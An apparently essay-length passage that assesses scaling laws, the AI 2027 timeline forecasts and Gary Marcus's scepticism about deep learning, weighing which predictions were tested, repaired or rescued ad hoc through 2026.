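L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since no predictor can always guess the next token. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from its limited training data. The researchers chose E, A, B, α and β to fit their results.

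The formula has no term for any ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a multiplication problem, and a model goes from guessing those digits at random to getting them all right. Its loss falls by about 0.0002, from a total of two or three. A model could therefore learn arithmetic without any visible change in the curve, and its loss could also keep falling as the curve predicts even if it never learned arithmetic.

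*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that made scaling laws famous, warned that researchers still had to investigate whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks, and that its trends "must eventually level off". It also suggested that smooth progress in the loss might hide sudden leaps in ability.

Scaling also brings poor returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that in Kaplan and colleagues' fit, the loss falls only as the twentieth root of computing power, so halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power.

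### A repair that worked

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to spend a computing budget. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget C, a larger model has to be trained on less data. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73. By this rule, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model more than five times larger but not quite double the data. OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models followed this advice. By 2021 the largest had 530 billion parameters, but most of these models had been trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

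Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, found an exponent of about 0.5 instead. If D is replaced with C/(6N) in their formula, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). When α and β are about equal, the exponent is about one half, and with ten times the compute budget, the model and its training data should each be about 3.2 times larger.

This implied that DeepMind's own Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too large for the computing power used to train it. The team tested the prediction by using the same amount of computing power to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023, more than a year later, to be 63.4%.

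Hoffmann and colleagues kept the idea that loss falls predictably with scale but changed an auxiliary assumption about the best mix of model size and data. They also risked an expensive, public failure. They were less successful at explaining why Kaplan and colleagues had got a different answer. They attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually reduce this rate over the course of training, and Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the reduction to the length of each run.

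Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation and several others in more than 900 training runs. They first copied Kaplan and colleagues' set-up, which gave an exponent close to the original unadjusted figure of 0.88. The 0.73 figure included an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between changes to its parameters. They then corrected the set-up step by step on two collections of web text.

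| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the computing cost of the model's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and other training settings for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

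Leaving out the last layer had understated the compute used by the smallest models by about 90%, but that of the largest by only 10%. The warmup, when the learning rate gradually rises at the start of training, had been the same length for every model. Small models could spend their whole ideal training run warming up, so they seemed to need more data than they did. The batches were also too large for small models, so their parameters were updated only a few hundred times. Hoffmann and colleagues were right about the exponent, but the decay they had blamed made little difference, and the last set-up reached 0.5 without it.

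Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on RefinedWeb alone, but the result also held on OpenWebText2, which is the kind of check Meehl wanted against gerrymandering. Their estimate also came within 15% of Chinchilla's size, using runs with less than a ten-thousandth of its computing power. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately put errors into the parameter counts behind Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis, and the main results held even when the errors were fairly large. Porian and colleagues' repair to the scaling law does very well on all four questions. It doesn't support the scaling hypothesis, however, because all of these exponents concern loss rather than abilities, as Porian and colleagues acknowledge.

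### From larger models to longer answers

Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher at DeepMind, made the most confident statement of the scaling hypothesis in May 2022, when he declared on Twitter, "The Game is Over!" He wrote that it was all about scale now, and that solving the challenges of scale would deliver general intelligence. He listed larger models among those challenges, but also better memory, greater efficiency and "innovative data". These could require a good deal of invention, so his claim was vaguer than the slogan.

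By November 2024 there were reports that scaling was producing smaller gains, which the journalist Garrison Lovely collected in his Obsolete Newsletter. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the best-known believer in scaling, had told Reuters that gains from enlarging pretraining had levelled off. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.) OpenAI employees had told The Information that the company's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Lovely noted that Sutskever had a reason to play down scale, because his new company had much less money than its competitors.

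Companies now pointed to a different use of computing power. In September 2024 OpenAI had introduced o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on a mathematics contest for strong high-school students rose as it used more computing power on each problem. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, called this "the emergence of a new scaling law".

Marcus called it a "shell game". He argued that scaling had once meant predicting a model's performance quite precisely from its data and computing power, but now meant "I think it will get better, not sure how much". He expected the new trend to run out as well, and guessed that it would work best in closed domains such as mathematics, where developers can generate plenty of reliable practice problems.

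Marcus overstated how precise the original promise had been, since Kaplan and colleagues had predicted loss, not performance. But he was right that the new claim was vaguer. OpenAI's chart for o1 had no absolute numbers on its computing axis, so nobody outside the company could use it to predict the score for a given amount of computing power. The chart did show that each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power.

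The idea predated the reports about Orion. OpenAI had released o1 two months earlier, and one of its researchers, Noam Brown, had found years before that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Optimists could have put thinking time at the centre of their forecasts in 2022, but de Freitas listed a need for models that produce their output faster.

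Results have improved dramatically since then. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. This is a major success for those who predicted that longer reasoning would keep improving results.

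It is a less decisive defeat for Marcus, because he had guessed that the method would work best in mathematics. The optimists' prediction was hardly novel, so success in less tidy work would be better evidence, and there is some. In surveys that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used for its own estimates, Anthropic employees first reported that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and seven months later reported 4 times. The group suspects that employees exaggerate, and code is also easier to check than most work. Still, a model that helps run an AI company's research is doing much more than solving contest problems.

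It is harder to determine how much of this is due to scale. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had yet carried out a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. If that is right, the gains of 2025 came mostly from better training methods and longer reasoning rather than larger runs. They stressed that they were very uncertain, and their estimate came too early to cover GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI figures that Forethought cites, improved algorithms already contributed about 40% of the growth in effective computing power before the turn to reasoning.

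The new methods also use a great deal of computing power, so scale still matters. Measuring how much the method and the scale each contribute would require varying them separately, as Porian and colleagues did with their exponents, but the companies do not publish such experiments.

The claim that larger pretraining runs would be enough has therefore done badly, and Sutskever, at least, admitted this when he told Reuters that "the age of scaling" was over. The claim that more computing power helps when researchers keep finding new ways to use it has done very well. Optimists can fairly call this second claim progressive in Lakatos's sense, but not what they had been saying all along. If "scaling" comes to mean any method that uses a lot of computing power, almost no future success could count against it.

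### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

Forecasts with dates are easier to prove wrong. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. One of the forecasting models behind it used time horizons, a measure from METR. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecasters estimated when the 80% horizon would be long enough for an AI to replace the programmers at an AI company.

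They gave about 40% of their probability to steady exponential growth and another 40% to a curve that speeds up. The second curve starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times form a geometric series, 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...), which adds up to 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the horizon after t months is

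H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

which becomes infinite at t = 45.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out how strange this is. The blogger, a computational physicist, showed that the date of the infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%. An AI that started with a horizon of one nanosecond, and needed one of a trillion years, would still get there before the end of 2029. The forecasters had not varied the 10% in their simulations or explained why they chose it.

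The shape of the curve matters a lot. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon after 45 months would be 256 hours, or about six working weeks. One of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, thought the AI would need a horizon of roughly that length, while Eli Lifland thought it would need a horizon of ten years.

The evidence for the accelerating curve was thin. METR had found that horizons doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months since 2019. The forecasters noted that the faster rate rested on few data points. Ptolemy's successors, by contrast, could compare their circles with centuries of observations. titotal replied that a recent speed-up could be a blip or a move to a faster exponential, and that even if growth was accelerating, countless other curves accelerate too.

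Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it, accepted parts of it and revised the model. He still considered the model the "least bad" available, and argued that publishing it let others see and correct the reasoning. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* judged that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data, while *The practical value of flawed models* accepted the objection to the curve but defended the use of imperfect models. Lifland's point about openness seems right, since titotal found the flaw by reading the published code. But even if the model is preferable to its rivals, that gives little reason to trust its dates.

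The forecasters' dates have since moved both earlier and later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists the changes up to January 2026. The later changes are in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Each date below is a forecaster's median, the date by which they think it as likely as not that an AI will match top experts at virtually all mental work.

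| When | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point, when *AI 2027* came out |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: discussion with another researcher; Lifland: corrections to the model |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than the scenario; Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model completed |
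| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New ways of estimating coding progress |
| November 2026 | No median given; 35–65% chance before 2028 across the group | Same | METR's estimate of faster research at Anthropic |

Newspapers reported the changes up to January as a retreat from a prediction of 2027. The forecasters answered that 2027 had been their most likely single year (the mode), and that their medians were later. The mode and the median can easily differ. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, gives every other year less, and spreads most of the remaining probability over a long tail of later years, the median may fall in 2031.

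In June 2025 titotal, who had no wish to help them, wrote that 2027 was nobody's median. This suggests that the distinction was not just a convenient one drawn afterwards, although the note explaining it on the scenario's website dates from November 2025. The confusion is still understandable. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

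A forecaster who changes a date in response to new evidence, names that evidence, and moves the date about as far as it warrants is updating normally. Moving the date only because it is about to pass is an ad hoc rescue. A long run of changes in one direction is suspicious, because a forecaster who knows the next revision will be to a later date should make it now. Kokotajlo moved his median later three times in the nine months after publication, by about two and a half years in total, and then moved it earlier. He seems more likely to have been following the evidence, perhaps too closely, than protecting a date.

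Another correction shows how a repair can turn a failed prediction into a successful one. In their February 2026 review, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that METR's time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace their model had actually implied. Readers could check this correction rather than take it on trust, because the model had been public since April 2025 and the review reported both figures.

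The most dramatic change came in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. They admitted this at once and began looking for the error. The whole group now expects that during 2027 an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AIs.

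The failure is a reason to be cautious about the replacement. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three forecasting methods gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the numbers for all three, and by November they had abandoned that date. One of their new methods keeps only the runs of the old model that match METR's estimate. This is valid if the model is sound, but those runs come from the extreme tail of its results, where there is the least reason to trust the model.

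The forecast has an escape clause, since it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters stated this assumption in advance, and outsiders could check whether a government or a company had slowed AI development. If 2027 ends with human researchers still in their jobs and no such slowdown, the forecast will have failed. The reason might be a newly discovered bottleneck, but the forecasters would then have to say what else that explanation predicts.

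### Language models as epicycles

Some critics use "epicycles" to describe the language models themselves rather than anyone's excuses. In October 2025 Ash Vardanian, who works on AI infrastructure, called the models "the epicycles of intelligence". A large enough neural network, like a large enough stack of circles, can fit almost any pattern. Kepler replaced the circles with an ellipse, whose size and shape can be described with two numbers, while a large language model has hundreds of billions of parameters. Vardanian suspects that the models work without being fundamentally correct, though he accepts that there may be no simple law of intelligence to find.

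Rohit Krishnan makes a more careful version of the argument. In replies to readers on his blog, Strange Loop Canon, he wrote that models mostly learn patterns and not the "underlying generators" that produce them, and that this is why they make silly mistakes. He added that models find some underlying principles with enough data, but not reliably. One reader objected that many things may have no underlying generator. Another argued that people believed in epicycles for well over a thousand years, and that a model that invents them is therefore reasoning much as they did.

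AI's mathematical results in 2026 are a serious problem for Vardanian's version. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimization, reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that OpenAI had released an AI disproof of a famous conjecture about the corners and edges of high-dimensional shapes. The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Fitting old proofs approximately would not be enough to produce it, because a single wrong step makes a proof invalid.

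The same month, three computer scientists published a fast method for connecting a network with the least total link weight, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in a passage quoted in Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The method is compact and works on every possible network, so it resembles Kepler's ellipse more than a collection of epicycles.

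A correct proof is weaker evidence against Krishnan's version, which was about reliability. A system that makes many bad attempts can still succeed if a checker throws them away, and mathematics has unusually good checkers. Kepler also faced a different kind of problem. He had to find a law that nobody had written down from a table of positions for Mars, with no program to confirm it. An AI that found such a law in a field where people had only fitted curves would be better evidence against the comparison than another theorem.

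## The charge against sceptics of deep learning

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and it produced all the models in the dispute over scaling. Gary Marcus has argued since 2012 that deep learning will not produce general intelligence by itself. His critics say that whenever a model does something he had thought it could not do, he points to a new failure or says he was right all along.

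### What Marcus predicted

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus listed ten weaknesses of the method. For example, networks needed enormous amounts of data and were easy to fool; one had mistaken a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so he was mostly describing the technology of the time, not permanent limits.

Marcus attributed many of the weaknesses to one fault. He argued that networks can generalize to cases between their training examples but not beyond them, and illustrated this with an experiment from 1997. He had trained small networks to copy a binary number from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly, but when he gave them 15 they output 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the training had never required the last output to be 1.

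Some of Marcus's claims were much more specific. He wrote that commonsense problems, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son or whether a polyester shirt would make a good salad, "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for". He was wrong, since chatbots now answer such questions easily.

By the time Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had tested GPT-3 with a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus claimed more broadly that a model can get better at predicting words without understanding more, that scaling laws might stop holding, and that deep learning was perhaps already near a point of diminishing returns.

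His remedy was a hybrid, or "neurosymbolic", system, which joins neural networks to explicit symbolic rules. The rule x = y + 2 gives the right x for every y, including values nobody has tried before, which his 1997 networks could not do.

### Larger models and the old examples

In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described a cycle in which Marcus finds trivial tasks that a model fails, a bigger model does them, and Marcus finds slightly harder ones. Alexander gave an updated GPT-3 nine prompts that had defeated GPT-2 and six that had defeated the original GPT-3. By his scoring, it got between five and seven of the nine right and 4.5 of the six. The half mark was for an answer in which a lawyer wears a bathing suit to court but knows that this is unusual. Alexander expected larger models to keep fixing such failures, though he accepted that Marcus might still be right about what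 the models lacked.

Marcus replied a day later, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, that companies had fixed some of the examples but not the general problems. He also passed on a good objection from Davis, that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the old models got wrong. A model that answers every prompt correctly half the time, at random, would get about half of its failures right on a retest without having improved. Davis tried the full set of GPT-3 prompts and found a smaller gain, with worse answers to some prompts.

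That objection became much weaker in 2023, when the LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had answered all 15 prompts correctly. A model with a 50% chance of getting each one right would do that about once in 33,000 attempts. Commenters suspected that the prompts had been in GPT-4's training data. Someone replied that GPT-4 did just as well on reworded versions of a couple of them, which is thin evidence but points the same way as later developments.

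Marcus's remaining prediction about GPT-4 was harder to refute. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of bad reasoning within a day of getting access. A model that failed on only one prompt in fifty would be far better than GPT-3, but two people trying several hundred prompts would still find plenty of failures.

In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Steven Pinker defended the tests on different grounds, as a way to probe whether human language works the way GPT-3 does rather than to predict what machines will do. That use is reasonable, but it does not support a forecast about AI because, as Pinker notes, a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently.

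### Marcus marks his own work

Marcus has revisited the 2022 essay at least twice. In *Two years later* (2024), he went through it almost line by line and marked most of it "still true", although he would have softened the title slightly. Many of the lines he marked described the field or expressed doubt, so they could hardly have turned out false.

His assessment of February 2025, *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, is more useful because it says what he thought he had got right:

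- Adding data and computing power to language models had not produced general intelligence.
- Newer models were borrowing from neurosymbolic AI.
- There had been only one more giant leap, GPT-4.
- Models still made things up and reasoned badly.
- Competitors had caught up with one another and were cutting prices.

He conceded that the essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work. He called the essay "bang on" in most other respects.

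His point about errors was right, and he made it plainly in 2022. He deserves much less credit for the leap and the price war, which he found consistent with the essay only afterwards. By his own account he was agnostic in 2022 about how many leaps were left, and he did not spell out the argument about prices until the second half of 2023. He also counted DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as partly neurosymbolic because its developers used fixed rules to check some of its answers during training. But the network still had to work out those answers itself.

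### The word "alone"

Critics suspect that Marcus added the qualifier "alone", as in "scaling alone will not be enough", only after models began to succeed, but his published work shows otherwise. In 2012 he wrote in The New Yorker that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". The subtitle of his *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018) said that AI would need both deep learning and symbol manipulation, and the 2022 essay recommended "hybrid AI, not deep learning alone". Other sceptics were saying "scaling alone" by mid-2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Marcus has also corrected opponents who made his claims sound more absolute than they were. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* he complained that Alexander had portrayed him as saying that GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI to be a dead end.

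The actual problem with the qualifier "alone" is that it excludes different things in "deep learning alone" and "scaling alone". OpenAI made its reasoning models by training neural networks in a new way. Their success suggests that larger pretraining runs were not enough, but it is no evidence that deep learning was not enough, because the new training is also deep learning.

In his 2025 assessment, Marcus wrote that the need for new techniques confirmed his claim that the field would need something besides pure language models. In 2022, however, he had called for one technique in particular, symbol manipulation. If any new method counts as a success for him, his prediction becomes much easier to satisfy than the one he made in 2022.

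### Do tools make a model neurosymbolic?

Companies had begun to let models write and run computer programs as part of working on a question, and later in 2025 Marcus made the stronger claim that this had "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", a phrase quoted in You On AI Field Guide's *Gary Marcus*.

Marcus has a decent case. A network that multiplies two long numbers unaided may get a digit wrong, but one that writes a line of code and runs it will get the right answer for any two numbers. This is close to the division of labour he recommended in 2018, with networks for perception and symbols for inference, when he was already citing his 2001 book. His view was unpopular. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told European leaders that further spending on symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake". Marcus had already counted Google Search and the Go program AlphaGo as hybrids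 in 2022, so he did not stretch his definition to fit the new products.

But the definition is very broad. Marcus observed in 2022 that virtually all the world's software works by symbolic operations. If running ordinary software makes a network neurosymbolic, then almost any useful AI product qualifies, however much of the work the network does. The claim predicts something only if it implies that models without such tools reason badly.

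The International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025 was a good test of Marcus's view that reasoning of this kind needs explicit symbolic machinery. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said that its model had used no tools, and Google DeepMind said that its model had worked in ordinary language throughout. All the models failed on problem 6, as *Hurtling through 2026* notes. A year earlier, DeepMind had earned a silver-medal score with two hybrid systems. One wrote its proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, and the other was a successor to AlphaGeometry, a geometry program that Marcus had praised as neurosymbolic. The 2025 results show that the symbolic machinery was unnecessary. They don't show that hybrids are worse, because the problems were different and AI had improved generally over the year.

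Marcus could answer that these networks have learned to manipulate symbols internally, and some of his opponents would agree. An essay in Noema replying to *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* reported that many researchers believed deep learning was already doing symbolic reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science of whether AI reasons "far from settled".

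The same issue came up in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. While playing unfamiliar games, the model wrote itself compact notes on the state of each level and on what the controls did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called these notes symbolic world models and "extraordinarily vindicating". They support his old view that intelligence involves manipulating symbols, but not his advice that engineers should build the symbolic part in, unless OpenAI did so. He complained in the same post that nobody outside the company knew how the system worked.

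### ARC-AGI and moving goalposts

The games came from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019 while working at Google. The first two versions consist of coloured-grid puzzles that people generally find easy. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

| Version | Designers' reason for it | Early score | Later score |
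|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | To measure how efficiently a system learns something new, not how well it does what it has practised | GPT-3: 0% | o3: 76% (December 2024) |
| 2 (March 2025) | Brute-force search could solve many tasks in version 1; the new ones combine several rules | o3: 3% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% (November 2026) |
| 3 (March 2026) | Still puzzles cannot test exploring, planning or working out what the goal is; the new tasks are games without instructions | Leading models: under 1% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3%, or 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models (November 2026) |

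Whether designers are moving the goalposts when they replace a test that a machine has passed depends on what they had said passing would mean. When o3 did well on version 1, and before version 2 came out, Chollet wrote that this was not general intelligence, which would have arrived once nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, each new version is another attempt to find such tasks, and the relevant measure is how long it lasts. The first lasted about five years and the second at most 20 months. The third lasted about six months, if one accepts a score achieved with adapted software. GPT-6 Astra reached 99% that way in September, according to the designers' post that Marcus reproduced.

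Anyone who thinks that models permanently lack some ordinary human ability ought to find this awkward. A commenter on the LessWrong post about GPT-4 had pointed out that if a class of problems stays hard, someone should be able to build a benchmark that models keep failing. Chollet's team is about as good at building such benchmarks as anyone, but models beat each new one faster than the last.

ARC-AGI also provides some evidence for hybrids. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a purely symbolic program that solved 13% of the public tasks in version 2 for a tiny fraction of a cent each. The program reached 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard when combined with the neural network that had won the previous year, and the paper reports that the combination beat either part. But combining two methods that make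 different mistakes often helps, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score is three times as high, so the result is better evidence that symbolic methods lower the cost of reasoning than that reasoning depends on them.

### Bets and deadlines

Marcus has changed his tests for AI less than his critics suggest. In 2014 he proposed that an AI should watch a film and explain the characters' motives, the jokes and the irony, and he proposed the same test a decade later in an interview with Leah Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*. In June 2022 he and Wadhwa also offered Musk a bet over his optimism about AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

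Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, did agree to a bet with Marcus. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024) lists ten tasks, including the film test. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges decides, allowing roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task.

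At those odds Brundage needs to be at least 91% sure of winning to expect to break even, and Marcus only 9%. The list also favours Marcus. Three of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-quality books, to write Oscar-quality screenplays and to make Nobel-quality discoveries, all with little or no human help. Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the ten tasks, so it has to succeed at one or more of these three. In an early forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance. The bet is still open, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made the discovery task look much less remote. A win for Marcus would show only that AI had failed at three or more of ten demanding tasks.

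His comments on those results commit him to less. After OpenAI released a large batch of them in October, Marcus wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or might just exploit Lean and artificial training data, with no use outside mathematics. He complained, fairly, that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. There is some evidence on the other side. According to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had said that an earlier result came from a general model that nobody had tuned for mathematics. In September Marcus had predicted "loads of problems" for GPT-6 Astra in open-ended, real-world tasks. That prediction can be tested if he says how few problems would count against it.

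In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, another sceptic, gave odds of 3 to 1 that AI would not, by 2030, independently write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Less than a year later, in a statement reprinted in *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he conceded plainly that he now expected to lose.

Ed Zitron, a writer and publicist who attacks the AI industry, has made testable predictions about it. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Dan Luu asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favouring hits or misses, then read or skimmed the posts and dropped predictions that were untestable or nearly certain to come true. Luu judged him "wrong on roughly everything". For instance, Zitron had said that someone at Google should lose their job for forecasting 500 million users for its chatbot Gemini, which went on to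 reach 750 million. In 2024 he called Meta a dying company, but its revenue grew by 22% the following year.

One person did the scoring, from a list that a chatbot had compiled, and Luu expects the post to contain mistakes. But Luu was willing to rule in Zitron's favour, and rejected a popular claim that he had wrongly predicted OpenAI's collapse, because Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. After his failed predictions, Zitron wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found that from then on he made fewer dated predictions and many more that nobody could check.

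### How much time a new paradigm buys

Many sceptics conclude that the danger is far off because language models will never become generally intelligent. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that they never will, but disputes that the danger is therefore far off. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is nine years old. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. This gives a median wait of nine more years for an advance as big as the transformer, with a one-in-four chance that it comes within three.

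The numbers follow from assuming that we are equally likely to be at any point in the life of the current paradigm. If t years have passed, the chance that its successor arrives within x more years is

P(wait ≤ x) = x / (x + t)

With t = 9, the probability is 9/18, or a half, for a wait of nine years and 3/12, or a quarter, for a wait of three. If the missing advance is as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, then t = 16. The median wait is then 16 years, and the probability reaches a quarter after a little over five years.

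Alexander expects things to go faster than this, because the number of researchers is growing and AI can help them. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, but he argues that companies spent most of that time building computing power, which they now have. If language models stall, he expects "a few months of confusion" before a new method lets progress resume, so a stall of several years would count against his view.

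The same formula gives a one-in-four chance that the wait will exceed 27 years. This makes the argument a poor guide to when general intelligence will arrive, though that hardly matters if the aim is to show that people should worry now.

The result also depends on which past advance one measures from. Alexander's list of landmarks begins with neural networks in the 1950s and ends with chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. The one-in-four point is more than 20 years away if measured from the first and eight months away if measured from the last. He rules out the 1950s because the brain is a neural network, and Marcus, who wants to keep deep learning and add to it, would probably agree. But Marcus might well say that the missing advance is bigger than the transformer, or that it will take several steps. The formula cannot settle that, because one must assume the size of the missing advance to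 get a date from it.
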